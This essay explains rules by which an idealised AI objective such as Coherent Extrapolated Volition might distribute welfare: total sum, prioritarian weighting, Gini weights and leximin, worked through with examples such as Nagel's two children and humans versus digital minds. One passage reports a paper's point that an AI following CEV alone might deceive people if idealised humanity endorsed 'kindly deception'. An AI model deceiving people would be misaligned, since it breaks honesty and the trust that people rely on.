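# Sum, Priority or Equality: How an Idealised AI Objective Should Distribute Welfare

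## What an idealised objective is and why it needs a rule of distribution

An idealised objective is a goal for an artificial intelligence (AI) that its designers derive from what people would want after ideal reflection, with better information and more time to think. The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), usually called CEV. If such an objective includes promoting welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the being that lives it, it also needs a rule of distribution to decide whose welfare to promote when the AI cannot promote everyone's at once.

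Suppose an AI can spend a block of computing power and energy on either a thousand humans or a million digital minds, which run on computer hardware and may have welfare of their own. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives a hypothetical rate of exchange, in which the energy that sustains one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, a block that runs the million digital minds for one year would keep the thousand humans alive for a little over eight years, so the choice is between a million years of digital life and about 8,300 years of human life.

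The instruction "promote welfare" does not specify which the AI should choose. If the AI adds up years of life, weighted by how good they are, it will pick the digital minds so long as a digital year is worth more than about 1/120 of a human one. If it helps whoever is worst off, it must first find out how well off each group already is, and it could then choose either. The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows what a digital mind would cost to run or whether it would have any welfare at all.

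### From what people ask for to what they would want

Yudkowsky introduces his idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A anyway has followed Fred's request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred wants in the fuller sense, the choice he would make if he knew where the diamond was. To extrapolate Fred's volition is to take a model of his mind, add what he is missing, and work out what he would then choose.

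The diamond case needs only one extra fact, but other cases need much more. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind might find that he is really acting out of hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. This extrapolation changes Fred's motives as well as his beliefs, and its result is further from anything Fred would accept today. Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance", and he wants an AI to be more cautious about acting on a wish when its distance is greater.

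CEV applies the same treatment to humankind as a whole. It is based on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if they had grown up further together, wherever the resulting wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes extrapolating each person's wishes in three directions: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-understanding, with some added self-control. It says the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would object after extrapolation, but should leave pizza toppings alone, because people might never agree on them.

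In both versions, CEV is a starting procedure for finding out what people want, rather than a fixed list of values. Yudkowsky calls it an "initial dynamic". Its output might be a constitution, a different kind of AI, or an orderly shutdown, and the procedure can rewrite or replace itself along the way. So anyone who says that CEV would promote welfare, or would weight it in some particular way, is guessing at its output.

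The guess may fail because there is no common output to find. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity shares a hidden goal, and denies that human cultures build their ethics on a common core. On that view, people's idealised wishes about distribution might never converge. Leaving the matter alone, as with pizza, is hardly an option here, because the block of energy will support humans, digital minds, a mixture or nobody, and each of these is a distribution. Arbital considers a closer case, in which two people want juice and the helper can bring only one kind. The helper should look for a kind that both like and, failing that, use something like a coin flip to decide who gets their way. That fallback is workable for juice, but with a million lives on one side it looks more like a substantive moral position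 that somebody would have to defend.

### Content and procedure

Distribution matters both to the content of an idealised objective and to the procedure that produces it. The content includes how the AI combines the welfare of all the beings its actions affect. The procedure determines how much each person's idealised wishes count in deciding what the AI will do. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) makes a closely related distinction between moral aggregation, which combines morally relevant considerations into one judgement, and social aggregation, which combines the views of many people.

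Treating people equally in the procedure for choosing an objective does not guarantee that the objective itself will treat them equally. For example, three people might have to choose between two outcomes, with welfare measured in made-up units.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Skewed | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Each person has one vote and votes for his or her own welfare, so Skewed wins by two to one. Yet Skewed has the lower total, its worst-off person is worse off, and its welfare levels are less equal. It is the worse outcome whether one adds up welfare, gives extra weight to the worse off, or counts inequality as bad in itself. A grossly unequal procedure can also pick the equal outcome, as it would if only Cy had a vote.

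The example assumes that people vote selfishly and that every vote counts equally, but CEV does not require either assumption. If Ann would come to care about fairness on reflection, Even wins. Votes could also be weighted by strength, since Yudkowsky says that a strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity might offset a weak and confused one of 60%. If strength depends on what each person stands to gain or lose, Cy's loss of four units outweighs the one unit each that Ann and Ben gain, and Even wins again. But part of the content is then built into the procedure, because weighting the votes this way requires comparing the three people's stakes and adding them up.

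Yudkowsky accepts that the danger may remain after idealisation. He imagines that 80% of people turn out selfish even after extrapolation and vote for a rule that lets anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. The majority loses nothing under the rule, and the victims have no vote. He calls this "a real possibility" and declines to add a safeguard against it.

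### What a rule of distribution takes for granted

A rule for combining welfare needs an account of what welfare is, and philosophers have three main ones. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Preference theorists hold that it goes well when the being gets what it wants, though many of them exclude malicious or unreasonable wants. Objective-list theorists count goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, whose value does not depend entirely on the being's own attitudes. The choice matters a good deal for digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a designer could give such a mind a single preference that is trivially easy to satisfy, such as that a certain red button be pressed at least once. On a permissive preference theory, that mind would do well with almost no resources, whereas a hedonist would first ask whether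 it feels anything.

Whichever account is right, the rules considered here assume that one being's welfare can be compared with another's. This is a strong assumption, because the standard utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern does not provide such comparisons. In that theory, a utility function is a set of numbers that represents one agent's choices, and if u represents them, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. Suppose a unit of energy would raise a human's number by 2 or a digital mind's number by 3. Maximising the sum would give the energy to the digital mind. But halving all the digital mind's numbers would represent its choices equally well. Its gain would then be 1.5, and maximising the sum would give the energy to the human, even though neither being had changed.

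We therefore need something besides choices to put different beings on a common scale, and Shulman and Bostrom find problems with the obvious candidates. Scaling utilities so that every agent has equal say might make a digital thermostat count as much as a complex mind. Setting the weights by what each party could extract in a bargain comes close to setting them by power, and doesn't help someone who cares about the vulnerable. Under certain assumptions, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports a weighted sum of utilities, but it doesn't determine the weights.

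The rules also require different comparisons of people's welfare. If the same people exist in every outcome, adding up welfare requires comparing only gains and losses, such as Cy's loss with Ann's gain. Always helping the worst off first requires comparing levels of welfare, to identify who is worst off. Giving the worse off extra weight, but not absolute priority, requires both kinds of comparison.

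Some rules also need a meaningful zero, usually the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. Adding up welfare doesn't need one in a fixed-population choice, where the number of beings is the same whatever the AI does. Subtracting one unit from everyone's score lowers each outcome's total by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. But the ranking can change in a variable-population choice, where the AI's action affects how many beings there are. Suppose the AI could create either a thousand humans with a welfare of 10 each or a million digital minds with a welfare of 1 each. The totals are 10,000 and 1,000,000, but if the zero moves up by one unit, they become 9,000 and 0.

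In the opening choice, the population is fixed if the thousand humans and the million digital minds all exist already and the AI is deciding whom to help, but variable if the AI would first have to create the digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom treat these situations separately, partly because some moral views recognise duties to beings who exist but no reason to create new ones, however happy they would be.

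### Should designers choose the rule in advance?

With so much left open, a designer might prefer to pick a rule and build it in. Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that anyone who wants an AI to follow the combined views of society must first decide whose views count, how to find out what they are, and how to combine them. The AI cannot answer these questions for its designers, because any process it might use already depends on some earlier answer. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, since in the United States and elsewhere women first gained the vote through a vote by men. He counts CEV among the proposals that face this problem, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) draws on his work in concluding that social choice seems unable to settle such questions. Baum thinks this strengthens the case for a predetermined objective, such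 as maximising the welfare of all sentient beings. The support is only partial because, as he acknowledges, a predetermined objective also requires a decision about who counts.

A second reason is that a procedure may fail to produce a ranking. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, cite Condorcet's discovery that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and Kenneth Arrow's proof that the problem is general. A social welfare function avoids such cycles by giving every outcome a single score. Their examples are the sum of everyone's utility and the utility of the worst-off person. They also warn that a bad function will do harm even if the intentions behind it are good, and they would have an AI act on the choices that society broadly agrees on. Arrow's theorem concerns procedures that use only each person's ranking, so a version of CEV that also weighed the strength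 of people's wishes could escape it, but only by assuming that those strengths can be compared between people.

Idealised people might also want the wrong thing. *Position* (2026) argues for a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that holds whatever people would want. Under CEV alone, an AI would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity endorses some kindly deception. The paper defends the floor on the grounds that almost any set of goals needs these four things to succeed. That is plausible for accuracy but much less so for a rule of distribution, because a society can pursue its aims effectively whether it adds welfare up or favours the worst off. Above the floor, the paper leaves the choice of values to pluralism.

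Yudkowsky leaves moral rules out of the starting procedure mostly because they might be wrong. Designers who install a few great principles seldom ask what happens if one is wrong, and removing a principle from such a system is harder than adding one later. He says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also thinks that programmers have no claim to a bigger vote than anyone else. He tests his own conduct by asking what he would advise programmers whose values he abhors, and since he would not want them to install their principles, he should not install his. Arbital adds that people who disagree about the answer may still agree on a method, much as two physicists who dispute the mass of the electron can both accept an experiment, particularly before the result is in.

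These considerations seem stronger for distribution than for many other moral questions, because a designer who builds in a weighting has to put a number on something that thoughtful people dispute. But the designer still has to choose, as Yudkowsky admits: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." His disagreement with Baum is about how much to settle beyond the procedure. If the designer hands the question over, the idealised people still have to weigh the rival rules themselves. Yudkowsky also allows for a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the extrapolated outcome before the AI acts on it and can only approve it or stop it. If that outcome gave the whole block of energy to the digital minds, the judge would need some view of the rules to decide whether to stop it.

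## How the three rules turn individual welfare into one score

A rule of distribution starts from a list of numbers that gives the welfare of every being in an outcome. The usual way to rank outcomes is to turn each list into a single score and prefer the outcome with the higher score. This rules out cycles like those of majority voting, which can also arise when one person judges alone. Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, gives an example in which each outcome contains two people. Someone might rank (6, 6) above (5, 9) because it is equal, (6, 7) above (6, 6) because one person gains and nobody loses, and (5, 9) above (6, 7) because neither is equal and (5, 9) has the larger total. If the score is the total, (5, 9) comes first with 14, followed by (6, 7) with 13 and (6, 6) with 12.

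Philosophers have developed these rules mostly for whole human lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) counts only human persons and leaves other animals to future research. The same arithmetic would apply to digital minds if we could put their welfare on the same scale as ours. This section assumes a fixed population.

### Nagel's two children

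The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined having two children, one healthy and the other with a painful disability. He could move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy one would flourish. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2018), in *Equality versus Priority*, call the healthy child Ann and the disabled child Ben. In the city, Ann's lifetime welfare is 60 and Ben's is 39. In the suburb, Ann's is 70 and Ben's is 30. On their scale, 100 is an unusually good life and 0 is a neutral one. A one-unit gain does a person the same amount of good anywhere on the scale.

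The total sum is W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, where n is the number of beings, w₁ is the welfare of the first, and so on. The city scores 60 + 39 = 99 and the suburb scores 70 + 30 = 100, so the suburb ranks higher by one unit. That difference is the ten units Ann gains from the suburb minus the nine Ben gains from the city, and nothing else affects the ranking.

Prioritarian weighting applies a function g to each person's welfare before adding: W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ). The function must be increasing, so that more welfare always raises the score, and concave, so that each further unit raises it by less. If g is the square root, for example, Ben's rise from 30 to 39 adds 0.77 to the score, while Ann's rise from 60 to 70 adds only 0.62. Ben's gain of nine units therefore counts for more than Ann's gain of ten, and the city gets the higher score.

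Many functions are increasing and concave. The standard choice is a family named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, and also known as isoelastic, which Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, sets out and criticises:

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), with g(w) = log w when γ = 1.

Here γ is the priority parameter, which sets how quickly welfare loses weight as a person becomes better off. When γ is 0, g(w) is just w, and the rule reduces to the total sum. When γ is ½, g(w) is twice the square root of w. When γ is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm replaces it. When γ is above 1, w^(1−γ) shrinks as welfare rises, but dividing by the negative number 1−γ makes the function increasing again. The resulting scores can be negative, which is not a problem because only their order matters.

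The parameter γ controls how much more a small gain counts when it goes to someone worse off. A small gain to someone at welfare level w is weighted by 1/w^γ. So if one person has half the welfare of another, the same small gain counts 2^γ times as much for the worse-off person. That is twice as much at γ = 1 and four times as much at γ = 2.

For the two children, the city and the suburb score the same when

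60^(1−γ) + 39^(1−γ) = 70^(1−γ) + 30^(1−γ),

and apart from γ = 1, where both sides are trivially 2 and the logarithm takes over, the solution is γ ≈ 0.166. Below that value the suburb wins, and above it the city does. This is a very mild degree of priority, under which a small gain at 30 counts about 1.12 times as much as one at 60. Mild priority is enough because the two gains are so nearly equal.

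Nagel's own version was harder because he stipulated that the healthy child's gain is "substantially greater" (quoted in Parfit 1995, *Equality or Priority?*). Parfit's figures, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports them, are 20 and 10 in the city and 25 and 9 in the suburb, so the healthy child gains five units from the suburb and the other child gains one from the city. With these figures, the choice switches from the suburb to the city only when γ reaches about 1.88. An AI with γ = 1 would therefore choose the city on Otsuka and Voorhoeve's figures and the suburb on Parfit's, so telling it to "give priority to the worse off" is not enough to settle the choice.

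### Weights that depend on rank

Egalitarian weighting can take several forms. Nebel and Stefánsson, in *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution*, concentrate on the generalised Gini family, which they describe as perhaps the most widely endorsed. These rules line people up by welfare and give each place in the line a weight, with heavier weights for the worse off. In the standard Gini case the weights are odd numbers. For n people ordered from worst off to best off, they are 2n−1, 2n−3, and so on down to 1, and the score is

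W = (2n−1)·w₍₁₎ + (2n−3)·w₍₂₎ + … + 1·w₍ₙ₎,

where w₍₁₎ is the welfare of the worst-off person and w₍ₙ₎ that of the best-off.

With two children, the worse-off child's welfare has a weight of 3 and the better-off child's has a weight of 1. The city scores 3 × 39 + 60 = 177 and the suburb scores 3 × 30 + 70 = 160, so the city wins. Other weights are possible, but only their ratio matters in this case. The city wins whenever the worse-off child's weight is more than 10/9 of the better-off child's, because Ann would gain ten units from the suburb and Ben would gain nine from the city.

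The Gini score penalises inequality because it can be rewritten as n times the total welfare, where n is the number of people, minus the sum of the gaps between every pair of people. The city scores 2 × 99 − 21 = 177, and the suburb scores 2 × 100 − 40 = 160. The suburb scores lower, despite having slightly more total welfare, because its gap is almost twice as large.

A score can also account for inequality without using rank. Nebel and Stefánsson also discuss a rule that takes average welfare and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, a common measure of spread. The city has an average of 49.5 and a standard deviation of 10.5, while the alternative has 50 and 20, so the city scores higher if the multiple is more than about 0.05.

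Leximin gives the worst off absolute priority. It ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person in each. If those levels are equal, it compares the second worst off, and so on. Ben is the worst off in both places, with 39 in the city and 30 in the suburb, so leximin ranks the city higher without comparing Ann's figures. It would still do so if Ben were only a thousandth of a unit better off in the city and Ann were twenty-five units worse off there.

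Leximin is also the one rule that can't be expressed as a single score. It is "lexicographic", meaning that it uses each consideration only to break ties on the ones before it, the way a dictionary orders words letter by letter. Korinek and Balwit note that no utility function can represent such preferences. Nebel points out that leximin ranks (1, 3) above (1, 2), but the order reverses if the first person's welfare in (1, 3) drops below 1 by any amount. Scoring each outcome by its worst-off person would avoid this abrupt reversal, but it would treat (1, 3) and (1, 2) as equally good.

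Scores from different rules cannot be compared directly, since 177 and 7.76 are in different units. They can be converted to the equally-distributed equivalent, which Otsuka and Voorhoeve use to explain egalitarian rules. This is the welfare level at which an equal distribution would be exactly as good as the actual unequal one.

| Rule | City score | Suburb score | City, equal equivalent | Suburb, equal equivalent |
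|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sum (γ = 0) | 99 | 100 | 49.5 | 50.0 |
| Priority, γ = 0.5 | 27.98 | 27.69 | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| Priority, γ = 1 | 7.76 | 7.65 | 48.4 | 45.8 |
| Priority, γ = 2 | −0.042 | −0.048 | 47.3 | 42.0 |
| Gini weights | 177 | 160 | 44.3 | 40.0 |
| Leximin | none (compare 39) | none (compare 30) | none | none |

At γ = 2, the suburb is as good as a place where both children have 42, although its two children average 50. As γ rises without limit, the equivalents for the two options fall towards 39 and 30, the welfare of the worse-off child in each, and the ranking approaches leximin. Rank weights also approach leximin as each weight becomes far larger than the next, while equal rank weights give the total sum.

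### Diminishing returns to resources and to welfare

Maximising total welfare often means sharing resources, because they usually yield less welfare the more of them a person already has. Suppose two people each get welfare of 10√r from r units of resources, and there are 100 units to divide. Giving everything to one person produces a total of 100, while giving each person 50 units produces about 70.7 each, a total of about 141. Equal division maximises the total here, so the rule can appear to favour the worse off even though it attaches no value to equality and gives no one's welfare extra weight. Ghatanathoah (2012), in *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?*, adds that this reason for sharing disappears with a being whose returns from resources do not diminish.

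Priority rests on a different claim, that each extra unit of welfare counts for less the more welfare a person already has. Suppose that, once the effects of resources are counted, two people have welfare of 100 and 0 in one outcome and 50 and 50 in another. The total sum ranks these outcomes equally. The square-root rule ranks the equal outcome higher, since √50 + √50 is about 14.1 while √100 + √0 = 10. Someone who accepts both claims discounts twice, first when converting resources into welfare and then when converting welfare into moral value.

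The two discounts are easy to confuse, partly because of how the formulas arose. Otsuka and Voorhoeve recount that the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Anthony Atkinson first applied a concave function to income, around 1970. Amartya Sen argued soon afterwards that the function should apply to individual utility if it was to express special concern for the badly off.

We also cannot separate the discounts by watching how someone divides resources. If welfare is √r and γ is ½, each person adds 2r^(1/4) to the score. Someone who wanted to maximise total welfare, but thought that welfare was 2r^(1/4), would use the same score and make the same allocations. That person would give no extra priority to the worse off, but would believe that the welfare gained from extra resources declines faster as people get more. So a designer could not infer γ from people's choices about money without a separate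 measure of welfare.

More than one scale could serve as that measure. McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, contrasts a scale built from judgements about how strong preferences are with one built from choices between gambles, and cites evidence that the two differ. The same ordering of outcomes could then rank them by total welfare on one scale and be prioritarian on the other. McCarthy concludes that intuition is a poor guide to whether a "unit of welfare" should go to the worse off, because it is unclear what the unit is. This seems to me a serious problem for anyone choosing a value for γ, though the rules still differ once a scale is fixed.

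### Whether other people affect a person's weight

Priority and equality both favour the city, but for different reasons. Parfit illustrated the difference with a comparison that Otsuka and Voorhoeve quote. People find it harder to breathe at high altitude, and would find it just as hard if nobody else existed. Likewise, on the prioritarian view, benefits to the badly off matter more because of those people's absolute level of welfare, not because others are better off.

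The formal version of this idea is separability, the condition that the ranking of two outcomes must not depend on the welfare of anyone who fares the same in both. A prioritarian sum satisfies it because an unaffected person at level 80 adds g(80) to both scores, which leaves the difference between them unchanged.

Rank weights fail this condition. Consider a choice between (5, 5) and (10, 3), a pair that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to explain separability. Under the Gini weights for two people, the equal outcome wins by 3 × 5 + 5 = 20 to 3 × 3 + 10 = 19. Now add a distant third person, who has 80 whatever happens. The weights become 5, 3 and 1:

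- (5, 5, 80) scores 5 × 5 + 3 × 5 + 80 = 120.
- (10, 3, 80) scores 5 × 3 + 3 × 10 + 80 = 125.

Adding the third person reverses the verdict, although the choice makes no difference to that person. If (10, 3) is chosen over (5, 5), one person gains five units and the other loses two, so the gain is 2.5 times the loss. In the two-person case, the worse-off person's weight is three times the other's, which is enough to block the exchange. With the third person present, it is only 5/3 as great, so the exchange goes through. In terms of gaps, moving someone from 5 to 10 now also brings that person closer to the one at 80.

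Changing the unaffected person's welfare can cause the reversal even when the group stays at three people. If that person has 1 instead of 80, the equal outcome again scores higher, with 25 against 24 for the unequal one.

The result in Nagel's case also depends on people the move does not affect. Suppose there are unaffected strangers who are all better off than 70. With eight of them, the children's weights are 19 and 17, and the city scores one point higher. With nine, the weights are 21 and 19, and the suburb scores one point higher. (Strangers worse off than 30 make no difference, because the Gini weights are assigned in order from the best-off person to the worst-off.) An AI using these weights could not decide where the family should live from the children's welfare alone. It would also need to know how many other people there were and how well off they were. Nebel and Stefánsson observe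 that many egalitarians care about everyone who ever lives, so the AI might have to include the dead and the unborn.

This isn't a problem for egalitarians in principle. If inequality is bad in itself, how others fare is part of what makes an outcome good or bad. Otsuka and Voorhoeve report that John Broome thought egalitarians should reject separability for this reason. The Gini family keeps a limited version of separability, which Nebel and Stefánsson call comonotonic separability. As long as everyone's welfare rank stays the same, the exact levels of unaffected people don't change the comparison. The verdict would have been the same if the third person had had 800 instead of 80.

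A formula that subtracts a measure of inequality is not always egalitarian in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem that every prioritarian ranking can be written as total welfare minus some measure of inequality. For the logarithm, one such measure gives 99 − 2.25 = 96.75 for the city and 100 − 8.35 = 91.65 for the suburb. Someone could use that ranking because they believe in equality or because they believe in priority, so the formula does not reveal their reasons. But we can still use separability to check whether the ranking ever depends on the welfare of unaffected people.

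The same entry gives two further conditions that distinguish the rules. The first is that moving a unit of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided no welfare is lost and their positions are not reversed. The second is that tiny changes in welfare must not overturn a clear ranking. The total sum fails the transfer condition, the Gini rule fails separability, and leximin fails the condition on tiny changes. Among rules that depend only on welfare, treat people alike, and count any gain that leaves nobody worse off as an improvement, only the prioritarian sums satisfy all three conditions.

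### What the formulas require from measurement

Leximin compares only levels of welfare. The Gini rule also compares differences, but its ranking doesn't depend on where zero is. If we subtract 30 from all four of the children's figures, the city scores 57 and the suburb 40, and the difference is still 17. The Gini rule also works with negative welfare.

The isoelastic family is more demanding. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, state that it requires a ratio scale, on which it makes sense to call one person twice as well off as another. Such a scale needs a true zero. The square-root rule ranked the city higher, but if we add 100 to all four figures, it ranks the suburb narrowly higher, because 160 and 139 are proportionally much closer together than 60 and 39. But multiplying everyone's welfare by the same number never changes the ranking. Nebel explains that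 the isoelastic rules are the only prioritarian ones with this property, and that it is the family's main attraction. It seems absurd that a ranking should depend on the size of the units we use to measure welfare.

This family of functions doesn't work when some lives are worse than nothing. Negative numbers have no real square root or logarithm, so for some values of γ the formula gives no score. For others it gives a score but ranks outcomes very badly. At γ = 3, someone at −1 contributes −0.5 to the score and someone at −2 contributes −0.125, so making a miserable life more miserable raises the score. At γ = 2/3, the function is three times the cube root. Two people at −8 and −1 then score −9, and taking a unit from the worse off and giving it to the other raises the score to about −6.2.

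Placing zero at the worst level that anyone could reach in the available options would avoid negative numbers, but then adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the others is better. Nebel shows this using the square-root rule. Suppose two equally miserable people could each gain one unit, or one of them could gain three. With zero at their present level, the options are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and helping both is better. Now suppose a third option would make both of them 100 units worse off. Zero moves down to that level, the original options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and helping only one of them is now better.

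No prioritarian curve can handle lives on both sides of zero and also, like the isoelastic family, give rankings that don't depend on the unit of welfare. Nebel's proof runs roughly as follows. Suppose everyone starts at zero, and a loss of d to one person exactly cancels a gain of 1 to another. If units don't matter, a loss of 2d must also exactly cancel a gain of 2. Separability implies that two people gaining 1 each and two others losing d each also cancel out. That outcome has the same total as one person gaining 2 and another losing 2d, but the gains and losses are spread more evenly, so any prioritarian must call it better. This is a contradiction, because both outcomes are exactly as good as everyone staying at zero.

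Nebel would drop the requirement that multiplying everyone's welfare never matters, arguing that it confuses a change of units with a real change in how well people live. Measuring the same lives in smaller units should change nothing, but a rule may reasonably respond differently if everyone really becomes ten times better off. Dropping the requirement allows curves such as g(w) = −e^(−aw), where e is the constant 2.718… and a is a positive number. This curve is increasing and concave at every level of welfare, including below zero. However, a has a meaning only relative to a particular unit of welfare, so a designer who wanted an AI to use this curve would have to specify that unit for both humans and digital minds.

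## Arguments for adding welfare up and for weighting it

The best-known argument for adding welfare up starts from choices whose results depend on chance. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a weighted sum of utilities from assumptions about risk and unanimous agreement.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed group of people who face lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Each person has a ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person, and an overall ranking orders lotteries by how good they are altogether. The theorem has three premises.

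1. The overall ranking obeys expected utility theory. Each outcome has a number, and one lottery ranks above another exactly when the average of its numbers, weighted by probability, is higher.
2. Each person's own ranking obeys expected utility theory too.
3. A lottery that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall. Two lotteries that are equally good for every person are therefore equally good overall.

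If all three hold, the overall ranking follows a weighted sum, V = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ, where u₁ is the first person's utility, a₁ is its positive weight, and so on.

The proof is easiest to see with two people, Joan and Karl. Write V(x, y) for the overall value of an outcome in which Joan's utility is x and Karl's is y, and let V(0, 0) be 0. Now compare two coin tosses. The first leads to (x, 0) on heads and (0, y) on tails. The second leads to (x, y) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. Joan has an even chance of x or 0 in both, and Karl has an even chance of y or 0 in both, so the tosses are equally good for each of them. By premise 3 they are equally good overall, and by premise 1 their average values must match:

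½V(x, 0) + ½V(0, y) = ½V(x, y) + ½V(0, 0).

It follows that V(x, y) = V(x, 0) + V(0, y), so the overall value is the sum of one part that depends only on Joan and another that depends only on Karl.

The next step finds the shape of each part. Joan's utilities represent her ranking of lotteries, so a sure 50 is exactly as good for her as an even chance of 100 or 0. If Karl stays at 0 throughout, premise 3 makes these equally good overall, and V(50, 0) must be half of V(100, 0). Repeating this with other probabilities turns Joan's part into a straight line, a·x, and Karl's into b·y. (This sketch assumes that every combination of utilities is possible. The full theorem doesn't.)

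Egalitarians reject the first step. When x and y are equal, the first toss always leaves one person better off than the other and the second never does, so anyone who counts inequality as bad in itself will prefer the second toss. McCarthy credits a comparison of this kind to Myerson. Prioritarians who apply the function g to people's final welfare can accept the first step, since their score also has a separate part for each person. They reject the second step because g is curved rather than straight.

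Premise 3 applies only when nobody's interests conflict, but once we know a and b, the weighted sum determines how to resolve every conflict between Joan and Karl.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine the weights a and b. Joan's weight could be a thousand times Karl's without violating any premise. We can't stipulate that the weights are equal either, because equal weights mean something only once we have put Joan's and Karl's welfare on a common scale.

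Harsanyi's second argument treats people equally from the start. He imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anyone in society, and argued that this observer would rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's utility. The observer must still compare being Joan with being Karl, so the argument assumes a common scale without supplying one. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, raises a different problem. Suppose someone imposes a great burden on you to give small benefits to many people who are already better off. Telling you that you would have accepted this if you had been equally likely to be any of the people affected is a poor reply. Parfit thinks self-interested choice behind a veil of ignorance is already so close to maximising the total sum that it cannot do much to support that view.

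The best-known objection to the theorem, made by Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that Harsanyi's utilities come from rankings of gambles and need not measure welfare. Suppose that on another measure of welfare, perhaps based on how strongly people feel, a sure 25 is as good for anyone as an even chance of 100 or 0. A utility equal to the square root of welfare would fit that ranking, since √25 = 5 and the average of √100 and √0 is also 5. If everyone's utility takes this form, adding utilities means adding square roots of welfare, which is a prioritarian rule. Harsanyi's premises could then all be true without supporting a simple sum of welfare.

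Greaves replies that "welfare" and similar words had no exact scale before decision theory gave them one. On this view, Harsanyi chose one reasonable way to make a vague word precise and then asked whether utilitarianism was true in that sense. Greaves calls the Sen–Weymark critique "a semantic storm in a teacup". That may be right about the word, but a designer still has to choose a way of measuring welfare. An AI that added up scores based on strength of feeling could act differently from one that used scores based on gambles, even if both were told to maximise total welfare.

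The premises are also open to doubt. If the individual rankings are people's actual preferences, everyone might favour a lottery only because they are all wrong about the odds. Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who argue that people have authority over their own tastes but not over matters of fact. The problem is less serious for idealised preferences, since idealisation is supposed to correct factual mistakes.

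### Weighting after or before the risk resolves

Otsuka and Voorhoeve measure welfare on the gamble scale, so a prospect with higher expected welfare is by definition better for the person who faces it. This removes the ambiguity but exposes a conflict between priority and each person's own interests.

Suppose that one person can have either a sure 40 or an even chance of 0 and 100. The gamble has an expected welfare of 50, so it is better for that person. If a prioritarian takes the square root of each possible final level and then averages, the sure 40 scores 6.3 and the gamble scores 5. The rule therefore ranks the sure 40 higher, even though the gamble is better for the only person affected. The same is true of any sure amount above 25. In the isoelastic family, any priority parameter γ above about 0.24 favours the sure 40. Once γ reaches 1, a level of exactly 0 scores minus infinity,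 so the rule rules out even a one-in-a-billion chance of it.

A prioritarian could instead take the square root of each person's expected welfare. The gamble then scores √50, or about 7.1, and beats the sure 40, which scores √40, or about 6.3. Pakaslahti (2014), in *The Rejection of Prioritarianism*, distinguishes these two versions and rejects both. Weighting expected welfare causes trouble when there are two people.

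In the table below, the safe option gives each person 40 and the gamble gives each person an even chance of 0 or 100. With "same luck", both people get 100 or both get 0. With "opposite luck", one gets 100 and the other 0. Each cell lists the figure for the safe option first, then the figure for the gamble. The last column averages the equally distributed equivalents under Gini weights, using Otsuka and Voorhoeve's method of extending egalitarian rules to risk.

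| Who is affected | Total sum | Square root of final welfare | Square root of expected welfare | Gini weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 40 or 50: gamble | 6.3 or 5.0: safe | 6.3 or 7.1: gamble | 40 or 50: gamble |
| Two people, same luck | 80 or 100: gamble | 12.6 or 10.0: safe | 12.6 or 14.1: gamble | 40 or 50: gamble |
| Two people, opposite luck | 80 or 100: gamble | 12.6 or 10.0: safe | 12.6 or 14.1: gamble | 40 or 25: safe |

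If the two people have opposite luck, one is certain to end up at 0 and the other at 100. A rule that weights expected welfare ignores this, because each person's prospects look good before the coin lands. But if the chooser learns who would lose, the gamble's score drops from 14.1 to 10, and the same rule favours the safe option. Without that information, the chooser takes the gamble, despite knowing in advance that learning who would lose would change the decision, whoever it turned out to be.

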